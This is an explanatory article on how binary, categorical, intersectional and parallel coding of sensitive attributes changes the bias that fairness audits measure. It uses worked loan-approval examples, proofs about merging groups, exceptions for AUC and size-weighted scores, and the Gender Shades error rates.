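# How the coding of sensitive attributes changes the bias that fairness measurements find

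## What are the three ways to code a sensitive attribute?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field of machine learning, study whether automated decisions treat some groups worse than others. Banks use automated systems to screen loan applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to sort job candidates. To measure a system's fairness, an auditor compares a rate across groups, such as the share of applicants who get a loan. A *sensitive attribute* defines the groups. It can be any characteristic on which unequal treatment is a concern, such as race, sex, age or disability.

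Data rarely come already divided into the groups an auditor needs to compare. A census file may list nine racial categories and age in years, so the auditor has to decide which people to group together. The rule that assigns each person to one or more groups is the *coding* of the attribute. Changing the coding can change how much bias the auditor finds, even though the system's decisions stay the same, because it changes whose results are included in each rate.

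### Decisions, labels and rates

A binary classifier is a program that gives each case one of two decisions, positive or negative, usually written as 1 and 0. Each case also has a *true label*, the outcome on record. For a loan, the decision is whether to approve it, and the true label is whether the borrower repaid it.

Suppose a bank tests its classifier on 100 past borrowers from one group, of whom 60 repaid and 40 defaulted. The classifier would have approved 48 of those who repaid and 6 of those who defaulted. The *positive rate* is the share of the whole group that gets the positive decision, here 54 of 100, or 54%. The *true positive rate* is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that it marks positive, here 6 of 40, or 15%.

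Two common definitions of fairness use these rates. Demographic parity requires equal positive rates in all groups, and equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. A lesson from the University of Washington describes equal opportunity as a check on false negatives, the qualified people the system rejects. This is the same requirement, because a group's true positive rate and false negative rate always add up to 100%.

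A "positive" decision can be bad for the person who receives it. In a tool that predicts reoffending, the positive decision is a high-risk flag, and the false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged. If the tool's labels come from arrest records, the true positive rate will be inaccurate, because the people police arrest are not the same group as the people who commit crimes. The positive rate avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels, but for the same reason it doesn't measure whether people deserved the decision.

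### One person under each coding

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) sorts the ways of coding a sensitive attribute into three formats: binary, categorical and parallel. The paper benchmarks mitigation methods, which are procedures that try to reduce a model's measured bias, and it separates the formats because the methods do not all accept the same kind of groups. All ten methods can work with two groups (binary), nine can work with more than two (categorical), and only two can handle several attributes side by side (parallel).

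The table shows how each format codes a 70-year-old Korean woman in a dataset with six racial categories (for example, Asian, black, Hispanic, Native American, white and other), two sexes and four age bands, the oldest of which starts at 65. Intersectional coding has its own row, although it belongs to the categorical format.

| Coding | Rule | In set notation | Her place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Two groups only | S ∈ {0, 1} | "Non-white" |
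| Categorical | K groups, each person in exactly one | S ∈ {1, …, K} | "Asian" |
| Intersectional | Categorical, with a combination of attributes as each group | S ∈ S₁ × S₂ × S₃ | "Asian woman aged 65 or over" |
| Parallel | Several attributes, one at a time | S₁, then S₂, then S₃ | "Asian"; "woman"; "65 or over" |

Binary coding groups her results with those of a young black man. When the attribute is sex, this coding loses little information, at least where the file records only two values. For age, the auditor has to choose a cut-off.

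Categorical coding puts the Korean applicant in a different group from the black applicants, but with six categories she still shares a group with people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent. A longer list could include "Korean" as a separate category. Binary coding is the case where the number of categories, K, is two, but the data don't determine K. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), for example, divides age into as many as ten bins to test a method whose inventors had tried it only on two groups.

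Intersectional coding defines groups by combinations of attributes. The set of all combinations is written S₁ × S₂ × S₃, and one of its elements is (Asian, female, 65 or over). A woman with these attributes is again in exactly one group, which is why Defrance and colleagues count this coding as categorical. The combined groups can still be broad. When Defrance and colleagues form them from US census data, they reduce age to above or below the average and pool the smaller racial categories to keep the samples large. The woman would then share a group with every woman of above-average age in her racial category, or in a pool of several categories.

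Parallel coding counts an older Asian woman three times, once each in comparisons of race, sex and age band. No comparison treats older Asian women as a separate group. Parallel coding therefore has fewer and larger groups than coding every combination separately, but it can miss bias that affects only one combination. Defrance and colleagues call the format a middle ground.

### Where the coding enters the formula

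The distinction builds on earlier work by the same three researchers. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, present a software library that adds a penalty for unfairness to the training of a model, and they write group membership as a row of numbers. Under binary coding of race, a white person is (1, 0) and a non-white person is (0, 1). If Sₖ is the entry for group k, f(X) the decision and Y the true label, then

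positive rate of group k = E[Sₖ f(X)] / E[Sₖ]

true positive rate of group k = E[Sₖ f(X) Y] / E[Sₖ Y]

where E is the average over everybody. In the first formula the numerator picks out the group's positive decisions and the denominator its members. The second does the same among truly positive cases. An auditor who recodes the attribute changes only Sₖ, while f(X) and Y stay as they are.

The codings also differ in what each person's entries add up to. In binary, categorical and intersectional coding, the total is 1, a condition that Buyl and colleagues call partition fairness. Parallel coding joins the rows for race, sex and age end to end, so the Korean woman's entries add up to 3. The library also allows fractions. An entry of 0.7 could record a 70% probability that someone is a woman, or how strongly a person identifies with a group.

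The fairret library's tutorial *Complex Sensitive Features* applies parallel coding to census records of 195,665 Californians. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The tutorial places two columns for sex, nine for race and one for age side by side and computes a true positive rate for each, using the model's probability scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The rate is 0.697 overall, 0.686 for women and 0.705 for men, so an auditor who looked only at sex would see a gap of about two percentage points. The rate is 0.706 for white people, 0.646 for black people and 0.507 for people of "some other race". Age remains a single number, so its column gives a rate that weights each person by age and does not correspond to any group.

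### Counting the groups

Parallel coding adds the number of categories in each attribute, while intersectional coding multiplies them. Six races, two sexes and four age bands make 6 + 2 + 4 = 12 groups under parallel coding and 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 under intersectional coding. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) gives the general rule that M attributes with two values each produce 2M parallel groups and 2ᴹ intersectional groups. Ten such attributes therefore produce 20 parallel groups and 1,024 intersectional groups.

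The same paper describes an even larger collection, in which groups can be defined by any selection of the attributes. It would include "Asian women" of every age as well as "Asian women aged 65 or over". For M two-valued attributes, this makes 3ᴹ groups, because each attribute can take either value or be left open. The file with six races, two sexes and four age bands yields 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 groups, including the whole population as one group.

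*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) uses FairFace, a collection of face photographs with seven labels for race, nine for age and two for gender. Coding these attributes in parallel gives 18 groups, while coding them in combination gives 126. Some of the combined groups may contain very few people. Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, advises users in its *Intersecting Groups* guide to print the number of people beside every rate.

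The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of groups. With two groups, one subtraction gives the difference between them. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) points out that |G| groups form |G|(|G| − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,128 pairs for 48 groups, and someone then has to combine the results into a single score. It also observes that most research on group fairness still assumes two groups on one attribute.

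### The claim about underestimation

Coding a sensitive attribute as two groups is simple, but Defrance and colleagues object that the "disadvantaged" group may contain subgroups that suffer much less than others, in which case the measurement understates the bias against those who suffer most. This happens because the merged group's rate is an average. If the classifier treats Korean applicants well and black applicants badly, the rate for "non-white" applicants falls between the two and does not accurately describe either group.

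Merging the subgroups hides nothing if they all fare equally badly, and the larger sample is then an advantage. But an auditor cannot know that they fare equally without examining them separately at least once. In the benchmark's measurements on census data, violations are also larger under finer codings.

### Other names for the same codings

Terms vary between papers. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* calls the groups of parallel coding "independent". *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) contrasts "marginal" fairness with intersectional fairness and gives white women older than 60 as an example of an intersection. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "single" fairness for evaluations that consider one attribute.

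The last of these papers also cautions that crossing two columns of a data file captures a narrow part of what "intersectional" means, namely whether a system's behaviour differs between the resulting groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality in 1989 to describe how forms of discrimination interact in law and society, as they do for black women in the United States.

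### Encoding as model input

In machine learning, "encoding" can also mean turning a category into numbers that a model can take as input. This is a separate decision from how to code groups for an audit. A bank can keep race out of its model, and an auditor can still compare the outcomes of six racial groups. ABCFair has a separate setting for whether the model receives the sensitive attributes.

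Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, compare the two most common techniques. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for members and a 0 for everyone else. The rows of ones and zeros in fairret look the same, but are used there to measure bias. Target encoding uses one column and replaces each category with the average label of its members. The paper's example uses five people from the data of COMPAS, a US tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. The one African-American person has label 1, the three white people have labels 1, 0 and 0, and the one Hispanic person has label 0. Target encoding therefore turns the three categories into 1, 1/3 and 0. A category with only one member gets that person's label, so the researchers also test *regularized* versions, which either pull the averages of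 small categories towards the overall average or add random noise.

Most comparisons of encodings measure only predictive performance. *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (Zhu, Qiu and Fu, 2024) tested 14 encoders on 28 datasets and found that one-hot encoding worked best for neural networks and target encoding for decision trees. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) found that the choice of encoding made only a marginal difference in a diabetes model.

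Mougan and colleagues found a larger effect on fairness. Giving the models ethnicity as an input improved their predictions on the COMPAS data but worsened the fairness measures, in some cases by a factor of ten. They then combined ethnicity with marital status, which made 46 categories, and measured the largest gap in true positive rate between any category and married white defendants. The gap was 0.26 with both one-hot encoding and plain target encoding. Regularizing the target encoding reduced it to 0.16, the same as leaving the attribute out. Their conclusion that one-hot encoding discriminates more than target encoding therefore depends largely on regularization. One form of regularization, pulling averages towards the overall mean, had almost no effect for gradient-boosted trees, one of the three model types.

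Even without the attribute as an input, the largest gap was 0.015 between ethnic groups, 0.08 between marital groups and 0.16 between combinations of the two. Some of that increase may be noise from very small groups. Still, under every input encoding in the experiment, the size of the gap depended on which groups were compared.

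## Why does merging groups lower the measured bias?

Suppose a bank approves loans for 360 of its 600 white applicants, 170 of its 250 Asian applicants and 63 of its 150 black applicants. An auditor can compare the three groups separately, or merge the Asian and black applicants into one "non-white" group.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 360 | 60% |
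| Asian | 250 | 170 | 68% |
| Black | 150 | 63 | 42% |
| Non-white (Asian and black merged) | 400 | 233 | 58.25% |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 593 | 59.3% |

The two positive rates differ by 1.75 percentage points under binary coding, so the bank looks almost fair, but black applicants are 18 points behind white applicants under categorical coding. The merged rate of 58.25% is an average of 68% and 42%, and an average is never more extreme than the numbers that go into it. For most scores that auditors use, this property is enough to prove that merging groups cannot increase the measured bias. The exceptions include one of the most common measures in machine learning.

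### Turning several rates into one score

An auditor with three or more groups has a rate for each group but usually wants one number. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) calls such a summary number a "meta-metric" and finds that noise in the group rates inflates it.

Defrance and colleagues take the largest relative deviation from the overall rate. If γ(k) is the rate of group k and γ̄ is the rate for everybody, then

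fairness violation = maxₖ | γ(k) / γ̄ − 1 |

The deviation is |0.42 / 0.593 − 1| = 0.292 for black applicants, 0.147 for Asian applicants and 0.012 for white applicants. The violation is the largest of these, 0.292. After merging, the non-white group has the largest deviation, and the violation is only 0.018. Buyl and colleagues divide by γ̄ so that a classifier cannot reduce its violation by giving every group fewer positive decisions. If the bank halved all its approval rates, the gap between white and black applicants would shrink from 18 points to 9, but the violation would stay at 0.292. In the version without the division, every group's result must lie within some small distance ε of the result for the whole dataset. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats this version as the typical definition of fairness.

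Fairlearn uses the max-min gap by default. Its *Common fairness metrics* defines the demographic parity difference as the highest positive rate minus the lowest, which here is 68% − 42% = 26 points. Users can instead compare each group with the overall rate, which gives 17.3 points. *DemographicParityDifference*, a function for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, returns the largest difference between any two groups. Duong and Conrad (2024) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* that this equals the max-min gap, so nobody needs to subtract all the pairs. They also allow the sum of the pairwise differences, but cite the fairness researcher Žliobaitė, who recommends the maximum after talking to legal experts.

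*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) extends its results from two groups to many by replacing the difference between the two with the maximum difference between any pair. The bounds become looser because, with more than two groups, the pair with the largest observed gap may not be the pair with the largest true gap.

A third option is to compare every group with a reference group, often the largest or most privileged one. With white applicants as the reference, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 for black applicants, 1.13 for Asian applicants and 0.97 for the merged group. US employment regulators apply their four-fifths rule to this kind of ratio. Fairlearn's ratio function instead divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.62.

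Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems and sorted 22 existing scores into three families. A *pairwise* comparison averages the differences between all pairs of groups. In the bank's data those differences are 8, 18 and 26 points, which average 17.3. A *background* comparison compares each group with a background that the auditor chooses. Black applicants are 17.3 points below applicants overall, 18 below white applicants and 20.4 below everyone who is not black. A *multi-group* comparison puts all the groups' rates into one formula, such as the range (26 points) or the standard deviation (10.9 points).

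| Score | White, non-white | White, Asian, black |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness violation | 0.018 | 0.292 |
| Max-min gap | 1.75 points | 26 points |
| Largest gap from the white rate | 1.75 points | 18 points |
| Lowest ratio to the white rate | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Average pairwise gap | 1.75 points | 17.3 points |
| Average deviation from the overall rate | 0.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Standard deviation of the rates | 0.9 points | 10.9 points |

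With two groups, the max-min gap, the gap from the reference group and the average pairwise gap are equal, so an auditor who uses binary coding never has to choose between them. Czarnowska and colleagues found that many of the pairwise scores in the literature existed only for two groups, typically men and women or white and non-white people, and that some cannot easily be extended to more.

Researchers also disagree about whether to compare groups by ratio or by difference. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) prefers ratios and gives an example in which the worst and best groups score 0.01 and 0.02 under one model, and 0.1 and 0.2 under another. Both models do twice as well for the best group as for the worst, but a difference would make the first look ten times fairer. Czarnowska and colleagues object that a ratio exaggerates small differences when both rates are low and understates large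 ones when both are high. Because the disagreement is about whether the relative or the absolute gap matters more, it helps to report the group rates alongside either score.

### Why a merged rate lies between its subgroups' rates

Write Nₖ for the numerator of group k's rate (here, its approvals) and Dₖ for the denominator (here, its applicants), so that γ(k) = Nₖ / Dₖ. When an auditor merges m groups that have no members in common, the numerators add up and so do the denominators:

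γ(merged) = (N₁ + … + Nₘ) / (D₁ + … + Dₘ) = w₁γ(1) + … + wₘγ(m)

where wₖ = Dₖ / (D₁ + … + Dₘ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the merged rate is a weighted average of the subgroups' rates and lies between the lowest and the highest.

Merging groups replaces their rates with a single rate that lies within their range. The highest rate overall therefore cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall, so the max-min gap cannot grow.

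For the fairness violation, the proof needs one more fact: the overall rate γ̄ covers everybody, so it does not change when the auditor redraws the groups. The distance between the merged rate and this fixed number is

| γ(merged) − γ̄ | = | Σ wₖ(γ(k) − γ̄) | ≤ Σ wₖ | γ(k) − γ̄ | ≤ maxₖ | γ(k) − γ̄ |

and dividing by γ̄ turns these distances into relative deviations. The first inequality is strict when some subgroups are above the overall rate and others are below it. The second is strict when the subgroups are at different distances from it.

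*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves the same property for a score called differential fairness. The score, ε, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities of the same outcome, whether approval or refusal. At the bank, the largest ratio is between the refusal rates of black applicants (58%) and Asian applicants (32%), so ε = ln(58/32) = 0.59. Merging lowers ε to 0.04. In the theorem, an auditor starts with combinations of gender, race and nationality and then drops some of these attributes. Dropping an attribute merges groups, since the group "women" includes women of every race and nationality.

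Later papers required any intersectional score to have this property. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) describes it as a key property and extends differential fairness to true and false positive rates. *Fair Without Leveling Down* proves it for a score that combines the ratio between two groups' results with the absolute result of the worse-off group. The first step of the proof fails if the score uses the average of the two groups' results instead of the worse one, which is one reason the paper gives for using the worse one.

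### What the weights are

The proof works for any rate that is a fraction of this kind, but the weights depend on the denominator. A subgroup's weight is its share of the people in the merged group for the positive rate, its share of the truly positive cases for the true positive rate, and its share of the positive decisions for *precision* (the share of positive decisions that are correct).

Suppose that 200 of the 250 Asian applicants and 90 of the 150 black applicants would repay a loan. The bank approves 160 of those 200 and 54 of those 90.

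| Measure | Weights (Asian, black) | Asian | Black | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rate | 62.5%, 37.5% | 68% | 42% | 58.25% |
| True positive rate | 69%, 31% | 80% | 60% | 73.8% |
| Precision | 73%, 27% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 91.8% |

Black applicants make up 37.5% of the merged group but have only 27% of the weight in its precision, because precision weights each subgroup by its share of approvals. If the bank approved only ten black applicants and five of them repaid, precision for black applicants would drop to 50%, but the merged figure would hardly move, from 91.8% to 91.7%. A classifier that rejects most of a subgroup therefore also removes most of that subgroup's influence on the merged precision. The weights of the true positive rate depend on the labels instead, so labelling errors can distort them. If the records wrongly mark creditworthy black applicants as likely to default,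 those applicants are left out of the denominator.

Buyl and colleagues' general formula for group rates covers several other measures. Accuracy has the same weights as the positive rate. The false positive rate is weighted by each group's share of the truly negative cases, and the false omission rate (the share of negative decisions that are wrong) by each group's share of the negative decisions. One of their examples, the number of false negatives divided by the number of false positives, can be greater than 1. The merged group's ratio is still an average of the original groups' ratios, weighted by each group's share of the false positives.

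Equalized odds is a definition of fairness that requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. For each rate, Fairlearn computes the gap between the highest and lowest group values, and its score is the larger of the two gaps. Merging groups cannot raise either gap, so it cannot raise the score.

### Dilution and cancellation

A merged group can hide a badly treated subgroup in two ways. *Dilution* occurs when the subgroup is too small to have much effect on the average. *Cancellation* occurs when another subgroup deviates in the opposite direction. Both happen in the bank's data, and the weights show how much each contributes to the gap between non-white and white applicants:

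0.375 × (−18) + 0.625 × (+8) = −6.75 + 5 = −1.75 points

The approval rate for Black applicants is 18 points below the white rate, but they make up only 37.5% of the non-white group, so they lower its rate by 6.75 points. If the bank approved Asian applicants at the white rate of 60%, dilution alone would reduce the measured gap from 18 points to 6.75. The actual Asian rate is 8 points above the white rate, which cancels another 5 points.

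Cancellation can remove a gap entirely or reverse it, whereas dilution only shrinks it as long as the subgroup has any weight. With 277 Asian and 123 black applicants, and the same approval rates as before, the merged rate would be 60.0%, equal to the white rate, even though the bank approved only 42% of black applicants. With a few more Asian applicants, the non-white group would appear to be favoured. The measured bias can therefore change from year to year because the mix of applicants changes, even if the bank treats each group exactly as before.

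The direction can even reverse when every subgroup shows the same pattern. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* illustrates this with invented university admissions, using figures from a study of kidney-stone treatments:

| | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

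Applicants of gender A get in at a higher rate within each race, but applicants of gender B get in at a higher rate overall. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises because three quarters of the gender A applicants belong to race 2, which has a lower admission rate, while three quarters of the gender B applicants belong to race 1. The merging theorem still holds, since the max-min gap is 24.4 points among the four combined groups and only 4.6 points between the genders. But the theorem limits only the size of the gap, not its direction, so an auditor who looked at gender alone would report a modest bias against the wrong gender.

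### Scores that average over the groups

The proof covers scores that take a maximum over the groups, but merging can raise scores that take an average. Suppose the auditor merges the white and Asian applicants. Their combined rate is 530 of 850, or 62.4%, and the only remaining gap is the 20.4 points between them and the black applicants. Before the merger, the average pairwise gap was only 17.3 points because it included the 8-point gap between white and Asian applicants, which does not measure how the bank treats black applicants. The same merger lowers the max-min gap from 26 points to 20.4.

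Czarnowska and colleagues point out that averaging over many groups also dilutes the measured bias when a system treats only a few of them differently. They saw this in a model that finds place names in text, which they tested on countries sorted into six groups by GDP. The model gave the correct label a lower probability for the richest countries than for poorer ones. They advise reporting every group's result as well as the summary.

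Adding up the deviations without dividing by the number of groups causes the opposite problem. Czarnowska and colleagues found that two influential scores do this, one for false positives and one for false negatives. In the bank's data, the deviations from the overall rate add up to 26.7 points. If the auditor split the black applicants into women and men, each with a 42% approval rate, the sum would rise to 44 points although nobody's treatment had changed. Czarnowska and colleagues propose dividing by the number of groups, or of pairs, to make scores comparable. That removes most of the inflation, but the average deviation still rises from 8.9 to 11 points because the worst-treated group now counts twice.

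Merging groups can also raise a score that takes group size into account. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) multiply each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, partly because rates for very small groups are hard to estimate. Black applicants then score 0.15 × 17.3 = 2.6 points, the highest of the three groups. If the auditor splits them into 75 women and 75 men, both with a 42% approval rate, each half scores 1.3 points, and the highest score becomes the Asian applicants' 2.2 points. Merging the halves again raises the highest score to 2.6.

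*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* raises this as an objection. An auditor who uses a size-weighted score must check the broad groups as well as their smallest combinations, since a low score for each combination does not guarantee a low score for the broad groups. Another reason the paper leaves size out of its own score is that the weighting gives minorities less protection. Leaving size out seems right for an audit meant to find the worst-treated group. In the bank's case, the weighting puts black applicants' 17.3-point deviation almost level with Asian applicants' 8.7 points, only because there are fewer black applicants.

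### AUC is not an average

Many models give each person a score instead of a yes-or-no decision, and researchers often judge such models by the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen truly positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen truly negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5.

Merging groups can raise the measured bias when the metric is AUC, the share of positive-negative pairs in which the model scores the positive case higher. The merged group includes pairs that neither subgroup had. For example, one subgroup might have a positive case at 0.9 and a negative case at 0.8, and another a positive case at 0.3 and a negative case at 0.2. Each subgroup has an AUC of 1.0. The merged group has four pairs, and the model ranks one of them wrongly, because the positive case at 0.3 is below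 the negative case at 0.8. The merged AUC is therefore 0.75. If a third group also has an AUC of 1.0, merging the first two raises the max-min gap from 0 to 0.25.

The merged AUC can also be higher than that of either subgroup. For example, the first subgroup might have positive cases scored 0.9 and 0.7 and a negative case scored 0.8. The second might have a positive case scored 0.3 and negative cases scored 0.4 and 0.2. Each subgroup then has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, but the merged group has an AUC of 0.67.

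Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the exact relationship. If AUCᵢⱼ compares the positive cases of group i with the negative cases of group j, then

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ AUCᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ = (share of all positive cases in group i) × (share of all negative cases in group j)

The merged AUC is a weighted average over pairs of groups. In the example with an AUC of 0.75, the four terms are 1, 1, 1 and 0, each with a weight of 1/4. The 0 comes from a comparison between the subgroups, which an auditor who computes one AUC per subgroup never makes.

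Kallus and Zhou (2019) derived such a decomposition in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, six years before Sudjianto and Liu, who believed they were the first to publish one. Kallus and Zhou also showed that the comparisons between groups can matter in practice. They trained a model on the COMPAS data, with "did not reoffend within two years" as the positive label and violent reoffending as the negative one. Its AUC was 0.737 among black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so by this measure it worked slightly better for black defendants. But when it compared a white defendant who did not reoffend with a black defendant who did, it ranked the white defendant higher in 81.3% of pairs. When the black defendant was the one who did not reoffend, it ranked the black defendant higher in only 60.4% of pairs.

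These results show that the exception matters in practice. A merged group's AUC can be lower because the model ranks deserving members of one subgroup below undeserving members of another, which is a real fault. The company behind COMPAS had defended its tool by pointing to similar AUCs within each racial group, but that comparison misses this fault. For AUC, a finer coding is safer only if the auditor also computes the terms between groups.

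*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) objects to comparing AUCs across groups. AUC summarises a model's performance over many cut-offs and gives more weight to those where a group's scores are concentrated. Groups with different score distributions therefore get different weights, whereas a court that detains everyone with a score above 7 applies the same cut-off to every group. The paper proposes using the same weights for every group, ideally those of the actual policy. For the court's rule, this means comparing each group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate at that cut-off. Merging subgroups can still push this difference outside the range of the subgroups' values, because the merged true positive rate weights each subgroup by its number of truly positive cases, while the merged false positive rate weights it by its number of truly negative cases.

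The Brier score and log loss, two other measures for scores, do behave like ordinary rates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Log loss is also an average over people, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. As Sudjianto and Liu note, both measures average over groups weighted by group size, so the merging result applies.

### Dropping a group or changing the reference

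Auditors sometimes leave a group out, for example because it is too small. Unlike merging, this can change the overall rate, because the group's members no longer count toward it. Suppose the bank had another 100 applicants, all Native American, and approved 45 of them. The overall rate would be 638 of 1,100, or 58%, and the violation would be the black applicants' deviation from it, |0.42 / 0.58 − 1| = 0.276. If the auditor drops the Native American applicants, the overall rate rises to 59.3% and the violation rises to 0.292, even though the bank's decisions about black applicants have not changed. The max-min gap is 26 points in both cases. Dropping a group can never raise this gap, because all the remaining rates were already included in the comparison.

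Changing who is in the reference group can also shift the measured bias. As long as the reference group stays the same, merging the other groups cannot increase the largest gap from it. But if the auditor merges the Asian applicants into the white reference group, the reference rate rises from 60% to 62.4%. The gap for black applicants then grows from 18 points to 20.4, and their ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.67. Two audits that both report a "black-to-reference ratio" are comparable only if they define the reference group the same way.

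### When two groups are enough

Binary coding doesn't change the measured bias when the data record only two values, or when all the subgroups merged into each group have the same rate. But subgroups can be equal on one rate and unequal on another. A bank could approve Asian and black applicants equally often and still reject a much larger share of creditworthy black applicants than of creditworthy Asian applicants. Merging the two groups would then leave measured demographic parity unchanged but hide the difference between them in equal opportunity.

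Merging subgroups into two groups can preserve the measured fairness violation, even when the subgroups differ, if the right ones are merged. Coding the bank's applicants as "black" and "not black" gives a violation of 0.292, the same as with three groups, because the worst-treated group stays separate. The conventional split into "white" and "non-white" gives 0.018. An auditor needs each subgroup's rate to know which ones to merge.

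The merged figure is still correct for non-white applicants as a whole. The bank is 1.75 percentage points less likely to approve a randomly chosen non-white applicant than a randomly chosen white one. At the white approval rate, it would have approved 240 non-white applicants, but it approved 233. This shortfall of seven combines 27 fewer approvals for black applicants and 20 more for Asian applicants than the white rate would have produced.

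## What do separate axes catch, and what do they miss?

An auditor who codes sex and race in parallel checks each attribute separately and reports the largest deviation on either axis. A bias that affects only a combination of the two can cancel out on both axes.

### The checkerboard

Suppose a bank receives equal numbers of applications from white men, white women, black men and black women, and approves them at these rates:

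| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Black | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rate is 50% for every group on each separate axis, so the violation under parallel coding is 0. Intersectional coding compares each of the four inner cells with the overall rate and gives a violation of |0.40 / 0.50 − 1| = 0.20.

Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In their own, more extreme example, a classifier approves every black man and every white woman and rejects everybody else. Each group on each axis still has a 50% approval rate, but the intersectional violation is 1. The same thing can happen with equal opportunity. If a coin flip decides each person's true label, the true positive rates follow the same pattern as the positive rates.

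The four groups can differ in size. For both axes to balance, a surplus of approvals in one group must be matched by an equal shortfall in each group that shares its race or gender. The same number of approvals is a larger share of a smaller group, so smaller groups' rates move further from 50%. Suppose 1,000 applicants are 400 white men, 350 white women, 150 black men and 100 black women, and each group is 20 approvals above or below half. The bank then approves 45% of white men, 55.7% of white women, 63.3% of black men and 30% of black women. Women, men, black applicants and white applicants each still have an approval rate of exactly 50%.

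An exact checkerboard would be unlikely in a system that nobody had adjusted. A near-checkerboard is more likely when developers adjust a model until each axis looks equal, because doing so doesn't control the individual cells. Kearns and colleagues report similar violations from standard machine-learning methods on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up in which common mitigation methods often met the single-axis requirements while combined groups still fared very differently.

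Crossing attributes two at a time can also miss bias. Suppose the bank also records disability, and all eight combinations of gender, race and disability are equally common. It approves 60% of applicants who have none or two of the attributes "woman", "black" and "disabled", and 40% of those who have one or all three. Black women are then approved 50% of the time, which is the average of 60% for those without a disability and 40% for those with one. Every other group defined by two attributes also has a 50% approval rate, so the auditor finds the bias only by crossing all three.

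An audit can't require fairness to every possible group, because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. They therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from the sensitive attributes. An auditor can search these groups by trying to predict the system's decisions from those attributes. In the checkerboard, an auditor who knows only an applicant's sex, or only their race, can guess the decision correctly half the time. Knowing both raises the success rate to 60%, which reveals the bias. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair group is essentially equivalent to this kind of prediction problem. No fast method is guaranteed to solve it in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice.

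### Why crossing the axes cannot lower the violation

Every group on a single axis is a merger of combined groups: "women", for example, merges white women and black women. Since merging cannot raise the violation,

parallel violation = max(violation by sex, violation by race) ≤ intersectional violation

Defrance and colleagues state this bound for their benchmark. It also holds for the max-min gap if the auditor computes the gap on each axis and takes the larger one.

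The bound holds only if both codings use the same categories. Suppose that sex made no difference at the earlier bank with white, Asian and black applicants. Parallel coding with all three races gives a violation of 0.292. If the auditor first merges the Asian and black applicants to keep the cells large, and then crosses "white" and "non-white" with sex, the violation is only 0.018, because this intersectional audit codes race, the attribute that matters here, more coarsely.

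Nor does the bound hold for the size-weighted score that Kearns and colleagues use, because merging groups can raise it.

If a bank with equal numbers of male and female applicants approves 60% of men and 40% of women, regardless of race, the ordinary violation is 0.20 under either coding. Parallel coding then misses none of the gap, and its larger groups make the gap easier to distinguish from chance. For example, in a face recognition test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, described below, searches with smartphone photos at a strict setting found the right person for 97.1% of men's photos and 93.5% of women's, a statistically significant difference. Men also had the higher rate within each of the three ethnic groups, but the laboratory reported no significant sex difference within any of them.

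### Face analysis by axis and by combination

The best-known comparison of the two codings is by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. In 2017 they tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Their 1,270 photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by sex and by skin type, merging a six-point dermatological scale into "lighter" and "darker". *Gender Shades* gives these error rates:

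| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
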